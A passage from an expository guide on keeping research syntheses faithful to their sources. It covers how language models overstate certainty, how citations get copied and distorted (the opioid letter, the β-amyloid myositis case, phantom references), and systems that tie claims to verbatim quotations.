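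Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first version. For X-ray sentences, the share that had become more certain kept growing, from 20% after one version to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more to remove, though this may not fully explain the difference. Deep research systems also rewrite their material several times, so a checker should compare the final sentence with the source, not with the notes.

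Instructions help only partly. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty reduced the share of changed sentences from 51% to 40% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64% to 42% for news versions. The instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards overstatement, and the remaining errors were split more evenly between too certain and too cautious.

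In a further test, closer to the work of writing a synthesis, the models summarised, paraphrased or simplified whole texts, including 500 academic abstracts, and the judge compared the individual claims. Between 15% and 25% of the claims from the abstracts changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These rates are preliminary because human raters have not yet validated the judge on whole texts, but the direction agrees with most of the results for single sentences.

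### Claims wider than the study

A sentence can also leave out the limits on whom or what a finding covers. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 agents that writes papers from a set of research results and checks each step. Two people audited five papers by hand, two written by the system and three by a single agent. Among 618 numbers, they found one error, a p-value in one of the single agent's papers. Among 179 sentences that made claims, they found five that went beyond the evidence, three of them in the system's papers.

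For example, ScientistCrew wrote that "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", which means that wrong labels in the training data make a family of simple prediction methods less accurate. The study had tested only one of these methods, logistic regression. Another paper stated that "F1 does not improve", but this was true only on average. The paper's own table included a setting in which the score did improve.

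One wrong number in 618 seems hard to reconcile with the results of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose rates imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the figures in their papers lacked proper support. ScientistCrew's checks can't be the main reason for the difference, since the single agent made only one error in 358 numbers without them. The more likely reason is the size of the task. Most of the audited papers reported small, tidy studies, whereas the agents in the benchmark ran experiments for hours and saved thousands of results, many of them similar.

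ScientistCrew's claim-checking program passed the overbroad sentences because it compared each sentence with a list of claims that the data supported. It linked the sentence about linear classifiers to a supported claim about logistic regression, then accepted the wider wording. When the same program read the finished paper without the list, it flagged the problem.

Nguyen and Bagci then added a list of what each study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers, tested only as logistic regression". With this list, the program caught four of the five overbroad sentences instead of three, and flagged 21 of the 173 acceptable sentences instead of 24. They wrote the new rules after seeing the five errors, so the improvement could be smaller on other papers.

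Keeping the same list for a synthesis would take little effort. The writer could note "adults only, four weeks, one drug" beside the 30% from the migraine trial while the paper is still open. If a later draft mentioned "migraine patients" or "long-term use", it would conflict with the note, and a checker could find the conflict without rereading the trial.

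## Tracing a claim to its original source

A citation can pass every check so far and still have little evidence behind it, because the cited work may only repeat an earlier one. Suppose a report states that 30% of patients on the new migraine drug have side effects, and cites a 2024 treatment guideline. The guideline does contain that sentence, so the citation passes. But the guideline took the figure from a 2022 review, which took it from Marsh and Oduya's trial. A reader who finds the figure in all three may count three pieces of evidence, when there is only one trial of 200 adults.

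### Following a claim back

Tracing a claim by hand takes six steps:

1. Write down the claim as the report states it, including the figure, group and period.
2. Open the cited work, find the passage that supports the claim, and copy its wording.
3. Check whether the authors made the observation themselves. If they cite someone else for it, open that work and repeat step 2.
4. Stop at the work whose authors describe how they made the observation: what they measured, in whom, and by what method.
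5. Compare the original wording with the report's. If they differ, the copied passages will show where the change happened.
6. Search for other studies of the same question, including any that found something different.

Where a trace should stop depends on the kind of claim. A pooled average originates in the meta-analysis that produced it, so the 16.9% rate of quotation errors traces back to Baethge and Jergas, not to any of the 46 studies they pooled. An estimate originates with whoever calculated it, though its inputs may need to be traced separately.

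A claim can also have more than one original source. *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) identifies three source articles for the claim that most academic articles are never cited. Their estimates of the uncited share range from about half to 90%, so a writer who repeats one of these figures has to find out which article it came from and what its author counted.

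Tracing a claim sometimes turns up no data. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, examined the idea that some patients who seem addicted to opioids are seeking relief from undertreated pain. The term "pseudoaddiction" dates from a 1989 article, and by 2014 it had appeared in 224 articles in the Medline database. Only 18 of these added to the idea or questioned it, all from anecdote or theory, and none tested it. In such cases, a writer can cite the 1989 article as the origin of the idea, but not as evidence that it is true.

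A writer who finds the original work should cite it for the finding, and cite a later work only for what it adds, such as a pooled estimate or a criticism. If the original is unavailable, the writer should cite it through the later source, as in "Marsh and Oduya, as reported in the 2022 review". Citing the trial alone would imply that the writer had read it.

### How many references are copied

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) concluded in *Theory of citing* that many writers cite originals they haven't consulted. They estimated how many by studying misprints. A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. Only 45 of these misprints were different, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors working independently would rarely make the same mistake, so most of the repeats probably came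 from copying another paper's reference list.

The simplest estimate gives authors the benefit of the doubt. It assumes that whoever first made each misprint was working from the original paper, and that everyone who repeated it was copying. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T is the total number, then D of the T authors consulted the original, and the share R who did so is

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

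In the fuller model, each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that cites the original. With probability R, the author takes the citation details from the original. Otherwise, the author copies them from the citing paper, along with any misprint. In both cases, the author makes a new misprint with probability M.

With N citations so far, the next one can add to the total T in two ways. The author can make a new misprint, with probability M, or can copy an existing one correctly, with probability (1 − R)(1 − M)T/N. After enough citations, the misprinted share T/N settles at M/(R + M − RM). New misprints appear at the rate M, so D = NM. Putting D/N in place of M and solving for R gives

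R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, the estimate is 45/196 × 4,105/4,256, or about 0.22. The share of misprints had probably not settled after 4,301 citations, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to 0.17.

Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the analysis for eleven other well-known physics papers, and the formula gave values of R from 11% to 58%. When they assumed that R was the same for all twelve papers and used simulations to estimate it, they got 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70% to 90% of citations.

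Authors should copy citations less often for little-known papers, because they are more likely to come across the original before a paper that cites it. If R is 20%, the model implies that about four of the first ten authors to cite a paper have consulted it. Across all papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, the model implies that about a third of citing authors, on average, have consulted the paper they cite.

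### Objections to the estimate

*Read before you cite!*, the first version of Simkin and Roychowdhury's work, concluded that only about 20% of citers had read the original, although someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. They defend the conclusion with two arguments. Before the internet, typing a reference from the original took no more effort than copying one, so an author with the paper at hand had little reason to copy. And an author who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. They concede that these arguments aren't rigorous proof.

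Neither argument covers a physicist who read the paper years earlier and later copied its details from another paper's reference list. Conversely, Simkin and Roychowdhury count anyone who took the details from a reliable database as a "reader", even if that person never opened the paper. R therefore estimates where references come from. The later wording, that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations, fits the evidence better than the claim about reading.

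A second objection is that misprinted citations are not a fair sample. Authors who copy can also make new misprints, so some of the 45 authors who introduced one may not have consulted the original either. The share of consulted citations would then be lower among misprinted citations than among citations in general. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept this, but reply that the misprints can still be used to estimate how often authors copy a typical reference. *An introduction to the theory of citing* gives the simplest version of their argument. Each of the 45 misprints spread, on average, to (196 − 45)/45, or about 3.4, further citations. A correct reference should spread just as easily, because authors who copy don't notice the difference. There are then about 3.4 copies for every citation taken from the original, and R is 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23 again. The argument seems sound as long as nobody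 corrects the misprints while copying.

Some repeated misprints have other causes. An author may repeat a misprint from their own earlier paper, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. Some slips are also more likely than others, but a misprint that accounted for one slip in fifty would have appeared about four times among the 196, not 78 times. The citation database also adds errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 misprints in the citing articles and found that 16 were not there. None of this overturns the main result, though the data are old and come from famous papers in one field. Authors who now import a reference from a database can cite a paper they haven't read without introducing a misprint.

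### Copied titles and quotations

Simkin and Roychowdhury describe two earlier studies that detected copied citations through errors in wording rather than in numbers. Broadus found a well-known book that misquoted the title of a paper, then examined 148 articles that cited both. Of these, 34 (23%) had the same mistake in the title. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that many of the other authors copied the reference from a third source, which would help explain why the share is far below 70%. The 23% is best read as a minimum, since a correct title may also have been copied.

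Hoerman and Nowicke studied a passage by Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six had all three distortions. Simkin and Roychowdhury note that this rate (86%) agrees with their estimate, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to nearly 100%. What was copied matters more than the rate, because according to Hoerman and Nowicke the distortions changed the meaning of the passage. The later authors therefore passed on a misquotation as well as a reference.

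Secondary citations made up only about 5% of quotations in the medical studies, but this is compatible with copying on this scale because checkers can recognise a secondary citation only when the author cites the intermediate work. If an author takes a finding from a review and cites the original trial without reading it, checkers cannot detect the copying. Those studies found about 83% of quotations accurate, so most claims copied this way probably still match the original source.

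### How citations supported a doubtful belief

Citations can make a wrong claim look well established. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (*BMJ*), Greenberg (2009) traced every statement of the belief that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed this belief, with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

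Ten papers reported original data on whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in the muscle of these patients. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres.

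Greenberg gave names to the ways in which later authors distorted this evidence:

| Distortion | What the citing authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The four supportive data papers received 94% of 214 citations, and the six critical ones 6%. |
| Amplification | Cite papers that contain no data on the claim | 63% of all chains of citations passed through one review. |
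| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found no sign of the protein in three of five patients and little in the other two. |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that come before other damage. |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper with nothing on the claim | 9 of 37 citations on the timing of the deposits led to papers that did not mention it. |
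| Back-door invention | Cite an abstract as if it were a full paper | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts. |

He also describes "title invention", where a paper's title announces an experimental result that the paper doesn't report.

By 2007, the network contained 220,553 supportive citation paths and only 28 critical ones. A path is a chain of citations from one paper to another, so the number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. An author who cites a single review adds a new path for every path that already starts at that review. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. The number of paths measures how thoroughly the claim had spread, not how much evidence there was for it.

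Greenberg then simulated a network in which every author who supported the claim also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers became "authorities", his term for the papers given the most weight by a network's citations. This is good evidence that selective citing gave the belief its standing. Greenberg didn't test whether the belief is true, and he studied only one case, so his work doesn't show how common such cases are.

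Others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers on lung surgery for bowel cancer that had spread, in which the one article questioning the operation's effectiveness was cited only twice. In the literature on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not, a much weaker bias than the one Greenberg found.

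The muscle disease case is also the reason for the sixth step of the procedure. Someone who traced the belief backwards would have reached four papers with real data and stopped there. The six critical papers were hardly ever cited, so only a separate search would have found them.

### Five sentences on opioid addiction

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick that became one of the best-known cases of a distorted source. A reader might start from *The opioid epidemic*, a review of opioids and the brain. It cites the letter for the claim that of 11,882 patients who received at least one narcotic, only four had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital". Porter and Jick had counted the cases themselves, so their letter is the original source and the trace ends after one step.

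Comparing the claim with the original takes longer. Becker's *BMJ* editorial puts the full group at 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom received narcotics. Their stays were brief, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, an encyclopedia article on the letter, reports that Jick told *The New York Times* in 2003 that the study had not followed patients after they left. The phrase "after leaving the hospital" therefore wrongly implies that the study did this follow-up, when the lack of it was the letter's main limitation.

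The letter shows only that hospital records documented addiction in 4 of 11,882 inpatients who received a narcotic, or about 0.03%. It can't support claims about people who take opioids at home for months. Even that figure may be too low. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases.

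In 2017, Juurlink, Leung and colleagues published an analysis of the 608 citations the letter had received. Inverse reports that in 439 of them (72%), the citing authors used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 (81%) left out the hospital setting, and that citations rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995. One citing author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

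Leung and colleagues found that four in five authors left out the most important qualification. They believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. That is plausible, but counting citations can't establish how many prescriptions they influenced.

Even writers who criticise the letter's influence get its details wrong. Inverse summarises it as a finding about patients with chronic pain, though Porter and Jick did not single out such patients. A digest by California Healthline gives the number of patients as 11,822 instead of 11,882. These errors are minor compared with the original misuse, but anyone who relied on such articles instead of the letter would repeat them.

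### When a model does the copying

A language model can repeat a claim without giving references that a reader could trace back to the source. It may also favour the version that appeared most often in its training data, much as Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduced highly cited references most accurately. If hundreds of papers state that addiction is rare and only one letter contains the original count, a model answering without web search might well give the popular version. A model with web search could do the same if its search returned those papers before the letter.

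This is still conjecture. Many articles since 2017 have explained how authors misused the letter, so a model may have learned the correction as well as the error. On the other hand, *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that favourable citations counteract attempts to debunk claims like this one, which would leave the wrong version in the majority. This could be tested simply by asking models what Porter and Jick found and counting how many answers mention that the patients were in hospital. For comparison, 117 of 608 human authors mentioned it.

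### Invented papers that gather citations

A trace can also end at a work that doesn't exist. This happened on a large scale before chatbots. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two others, which had 398 citations in the Web of Science database. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were conference papers, often from a series whose template included the example. Harzing and Kroonenberg concluded that authors had filled in the template and forgotten to delete the example.

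That explanation fits most of the evidence, but not all of it. Of 12 of the most cited papers that Harzing and Kroonenberg could read, eight cited the phantom to support a statement on an unrelated subject, such as semiconductors. They suspect that numbered references and a software bug caused this, but that remains a guess. Their case also shows a gap in the reasoning about misprints, because hundreds of authors can repeat an identical error by using the same template, without copying it from each other's papers. By 2019, the phantom had over 500 citations, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019).

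The best-documented recent case concerns Ben Williamson, who studies data in education and edits an academic journal. In a post reproduced in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026), Williamson describes a manuscript submitted to the journal that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to him that he had never written. A web search turned up a second version of the citation, dated 2022, with a different journal and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write that paper.

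The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found 43 citations to the phantom reference under a citation-only entry in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot may not be responsible for the whole chain. Tay thinks people may have caused those early citations by misremembering a paper or merging two into one. He also warns that the papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. The 2019 date seems quite likely to be wrong, since both versions that Williamson describes have later years.

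The form of an invented reference doesn't show whether a person or software made it up. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026), a re-audit of references in AI survey papers, found fabricated references with the usual mix of plausible but mismatched details. A language model could produce these, but so could an author working from memory or a reference manager with faulty data. Separate human mistakes are a less likely explanation when the same invented co-authors appear in several entries.

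There is better evidence that models can keep citations to a nonexistent paper in circulation. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom Williamson and Piattoeva paper, it wrongly confirmed that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post exposing it.

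Models may also invent the same paper more than once. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a follow-up study of the phantom, in which the author argues that such inventions are predictable. When the author had AI write ten essays on the same subject, 9.2% of the references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. Some citations of the phantom could therefore come from separate inventions rather than copying between papers. But the model could also have found the phantom online or in its training text.

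Tay doubts the last of these routes because such errors make up a tiny share of models' training data. He knows of no direct test, but suggests checking whether models reproduce phantom references known to predate the models. The Van der Geer reference would be a good candidate, since its human origin is well documented and it has more than ten times as many citations as Tay found for the Williamson phantom.

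## Writing from verbatim quotations

A writer can prevent many of these errors by first choosing exact passages from the sources and then writing each claim from them. If the passage stays beside the claim, a program can confirm that the passage appears in the source, and a reader can check the claim against a sentence or two instead of a whole paper.

Current models are good at quoting sources word for word, but they often quote too little to fully support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models medical questions, and 11 of them attached a word-for-word quotation to at least 90% of their claims. But the quotations fully supported only 78% of the best model's claims and 37% of Claude Opus 5's.

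### One claim, step by step

Suppose Marsh and Oduya's report on the invented migraine drug contains these two sentences, several pages apart:

- "Of the 200 adults who took the drug, 60 (30%) reported a side effect within four weeks."
- "In an earlier trial of an older drug, 15% of patients reported a side effect."

A writer who wants to state how common side effects are would work like this:

1. Copy the whole sentence about the 200 adults, with its page number.
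2. Write the claim from that sentence alone: "In a trial of 200 adults, 30% reported a side effect within four weeks."
3. Keep the sentence beside the claim in every later draft, so that anyone who shortens or merges claims can see what they rest on.
4. Run a program that searches the trial report for the copied words.
5. Compare the claim with the passage, word by word.

The program has to search the report itself, because the extracts that a research system passes along can already contain errors. The table shows how this check would handle four versions of the claim.

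| Claim | Quotation kept beside it | Do the words match? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a trial of 200 adults, 30% reported a side effect within four weeks." | The whole sentence about the 200 adults | Yes | Yes |
| "In a trial of 200 adults, 36% reported a side effect within four weeks." | The same sentence, with "72 (36%)" instead of "60 (30%)" | No | No |
| "The drug causes side effects in 30% of patients." | The whole sentence about the 200 adults | Yes | No |
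| "On this drug, 15% of patients reported a side effect." | "15% of patients reported a side effect" | Yes | No |

The program catches only the 36% figure. The claim that the drug causes side effects in 30% of patients goes too far, because some patients might have had the same complaints without the drug. A reader can see this by comparing the claim with the quotation. The 15% figure is harder to catch, because the quotation matches the claim and the writer cut off the words showing that the figure is for the older drug.

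### Systems that guarantee the wording

An early system, GopherCite, made misquotation impossible. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The system searched Google for the question and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, separated by special markers. Once the model opened a quotation, the system allowed only continuations that occurred in the page. After "60 (", for example, the model could continue with "30%" but not "36%". Without this constraint, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

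GopherCite generated up to 64 candidate answers, and another model, trained on human preferences, picked one. Human raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them of all of it. GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Reference answers that people had prepared for the factual questions passed 83.5% of the time. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest, its pass rates on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

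Exact quotation did little by itself. Menick and colleagues gave the original Gopher a few examples instead of the extra training and still forced it to quote exactly, but only 21% of its explanations passed.

A supported answer can also be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative.

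Anthropic's Citations feature for developers has the model point to text instead of retyping it. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that a program first splits each document into sentences. The model marks the sentences that support each claim, and the program returns their text and location. The location is a range of characters for plain text and a page number for PDFs. For example, if a plain text document begins with "The grass is green.", a citation of that sentence covers characters 0 to 20, including the space after it.

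This design rules out altered quotations, and according to a guide from Anthropic, the citations point only to documents the user supplied. It doesn't guarantee that every claim gets a citation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data to check that each value has one. Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature increased recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives, but this figure comes from internal tests of its own product.

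GopherCite and Citations both need the source at hand. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) proposes Quote-Tuning, a method that trains a model to quote Wikipedia from memory. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia. Training then teaches the model to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones of similar length. For Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, and the answers matched reference answers about as well as before.

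The score is a weak guide to accuracy. A 200-character passage contains 176 overlapping 25-character sequences, and one wrong digit in the middle spoils only 25 of them, so a passage with that error would still score about 86%. Readers also can't tell from a high score which article the words came from. For a research synthesis, retrieving the source and quoting from it is safer.

### Choosing the passages before writing

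GopherCite wrote the answer first and then looked for a quotation to go with it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse this order. Their system has three steps:

1. A model copies out the passages that matter for the question or summary, and a program discards any it can't find in the documents.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the planned text.
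3. The model writes one sentence at a time from its group of passages, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text reads smoothly.

The passages for each sentence then serve as its citation. Slobodkin and colleagues compared a variant of this system, in which the model planned and wrote in a single step, with Gao and colleagues' method, which cites whole documents. Both methods used Google's Gemini, and people rated the results.

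| Task | What the system cited | Fully supported sentences | Time to check a text | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 88% | 59 seconds | 4.9 |
| Answering questions | Selected passages | 94% | 35 seconds | 4.9 |
| Summarising several documents | Whole documents | 89% | 47 seconds | 4.7 |
| Summarising several documents | Selected passages | 80% | 22 seconds | 4.9 |

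Checking took 41% less time for answers and 53% less for summaries. Support for summaries fell partly because the test was stricter. When a citation covers a whole document, a detail from anywhere in it counts as supported. Of the 109 sentences that failed with selected passages, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often elsewhere in the same source sentence or in the next one. A writer can therefore avoid some of these failures by copying whole sentences instead of fragments.

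The method costs more, because the system calls the model several times, and a poor selection at the start can spoil everything after it.

Some systems leave the extracted sentences as they are. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) describe one for questions about clinical notes in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*. An extractor picks the relevant sentences, a language model drafts a template for the answer, and the system inserts the sentences into the template word for word. In a competition between such systems, it scored 42% and, according to the paper, placed in the top ten on the main measures. The group later developed the system into general software called VerbatimRAG.

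This design prevents hallucinations in the extracted sentences, but the paper's abstract makes the claim without that limit, and the model still writes the template. If the template began "Side effects were rare:" and the program then inserted the sentence with the 30%, the answer would mislead even though every quoted word was correct.

The extractor can also pick the wrong sentences. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 papers on language technology. To test the extraction, they retrieved five sections of papers for each of 20 search queries and highlighted the words that answered the query. Of the 100 sections, 53 contained nothing relevant.

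| Extractor | Share of extracted words that people had highlighted (precision) | Share of highlighted words that it extracted (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recski and colleagues' own small model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, a large language model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt that encourages longer passages | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53.6. Even so, about a third of the words the top-scoring model extracted were irrelevant, and it missed more than half of the relevant ones. The ranking is uncertain because the test has only 20 queries and Recski and colleagues chose the best settings on the same 100 sections. They also couldn't properly measure how much the people who highlighted the words agreed with each other.

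For a synthesis, I'd weight recall more heavily than F1 does.

A writer can delete an irrelevant passage in seconds but has no reason to notice a missing one. An extractor like Mistral Small, with a person discarding the irrelevant passages, may therefore suit the task better than the model with the highest score.

### Exact quotations that support too little

*Verifiable by Construction* has the most detailed evidence on how well current models support their claims with quotations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 74 subsections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each subsection, one about a fact, one about a particular patient and one about how to discuss the matter with a patient. The researchers put these 222 questions to 14 models and gave every model the same retrieved sections for each question.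 They told the models to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation.

Each claim then went through three tests:

- **Coverage.** The claim needs a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
- **Verbatim compliance.** The quotation must occur in the cited section. The program ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and reference markers. It also accepts an ellipsis if the parts on either side occur in the same order in the source.
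- **Claim support.** A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sees only the question, the claim and its matching quotations. It decides whether they support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

The table gives the results as shares of all claims each model made. For the "stricter prompt", the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, instead of a short one. For the last column, the judge searched the retrieved sections for evidence that the original quotations had left out.

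| Model | Has a matching quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, stricter prompt | Fully supported or evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97% | 60% | 79% | 93% |
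| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 59% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 54% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 36% | 46% | 86% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 36% | 48% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 46% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 31% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 55% | 21% | 26% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 8% | 29% |

The three lowest-ranked models often failed to follow the citation format. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, where most did not count. If each citation could cover up to five preceding claims, the model's coverage would rise from 50% to 86%.

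The other models usually quoted something relevant but too short. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Of the 401 Opus 5 claims that had a matching quotation but not full support, 347 had additions like this and another 40 were stronger than the quotation. Only two of the 7,049 claims with a matching quotation directly contradicted it.

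Long sentences are part of the problem. More than half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, and the quotations fully supported 28% of those, compared with 59% of claims under 25 words. But the quotations fully supported 72% of GPT-5.4's long claims, so length doesn't explain the whole difference between the models.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. In two repeat runs, Opus 5 scored 43% both times, so the 37% is at the low end. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on about 90% of 70 hand-labelled examples, but a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 64% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims instead of 77%, and for 30% of Opus 5's instead of 38%.

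Zhang and colleagues report that the stricter prompt raised support by 11.3 percentage points on average, but that figure covers only claims with a matching quotation. As a share of all claims, support rose by an average of 9 points, or about 7 compared with the average of all three earlier runs. This is still a good improvement from changing one instruction.

The last column of the table suggests that most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. But these rates may be too high, because a claim counted as recovered once the judge had copied out a further passage and the program had found it in the source. The support test wasn't repeated on the enlarged set of quotations, and the first round had shown that a passage found in the source often supports too little of the claim.

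The results also don't measure how well choosing passages first would work, because the models were instructed to write each claim as a complete sentence and then attach the quotation. A fair test would have the same models answer the same questions both ways, once choosing the quotation first and once writing the claim first. Until someone runs that test, the main evidence for choosing passages first is the experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, which used a model from 2023.

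### The supporting source and the source actually used

A quotation that a model finds after writing a claim can fully support the claim without having helped produce it. Wallat and colleagues tested how often a model cites a document merely because it contains the right words. They gave Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, real search queries with five documents each. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the model again.

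The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably matching words. When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The abstract overstates this result by describing it as unfaithful behaviour in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% is the share of planted traps that worked, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2024, and has no control run with unaltered documents, so some of these citations might have changed anyway. The experiment does show that word matching can produce citations, especially to documents on the right subject.

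Choosing passages first makes the model more likely to use them, but it can still draw on memory instead. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should also change the answer or the evidence behind it. A developer could test this by replacing 30% with 40% in the migraine passage and running the system again. If the model still writes 30%, it isn't relying on that passage.

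Looking for quotations afterwards also invites selective evidence, because someone who starts with a conclusion will usually find a passage to support it.

### Context, combined evidence and tables

A quotation can mislead when it leaves out the text around it, as with the 15% from the older drug's trial. Copying the whole sentence prevents that mistake, and keeping the sentences before and after it helps preserve qualifications that come earlier or later. Ellipses can also mislead by joining separate parts of a report. The matching rule in *Verifiable by Construction* would accept "Of the 200 adults who took the drug, ... 15% of patients reported a side effect", since both parts occur in the report in that order. Few models in the test used ellipses, so this hardly affects the paper's results, but a writer can avoid the problem by banning ellipses.

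More context from the same paper doesn't help if other papers disagree. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it. The only remedy is to search separately for conflicting evidence, as when tracing a claim.

Some conclusions need support from several passages. GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer, but the system by Slobodkin and colleagues can group several for one sentence. If one trial reports side effects in 30% of patients on a new drug and another reports them in 15% of patients on the comparison treatment, a writer might conclude that side effects were twice as common with the new drug. The writer should keep both figures and the calculation 30/15 = 2 beside that claim, because neither passage contains the word "twice". No quotation can settle whether the two trials are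 similar enough to compare, so the writer must also judge that.

Negative claims are even harder to support with quotations. Menick and colleagues point out that no short quotation could support "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A writer can instead describe the search, as in "none of the twelve trials we read followed patients for more than a year", and keep the list of trials.

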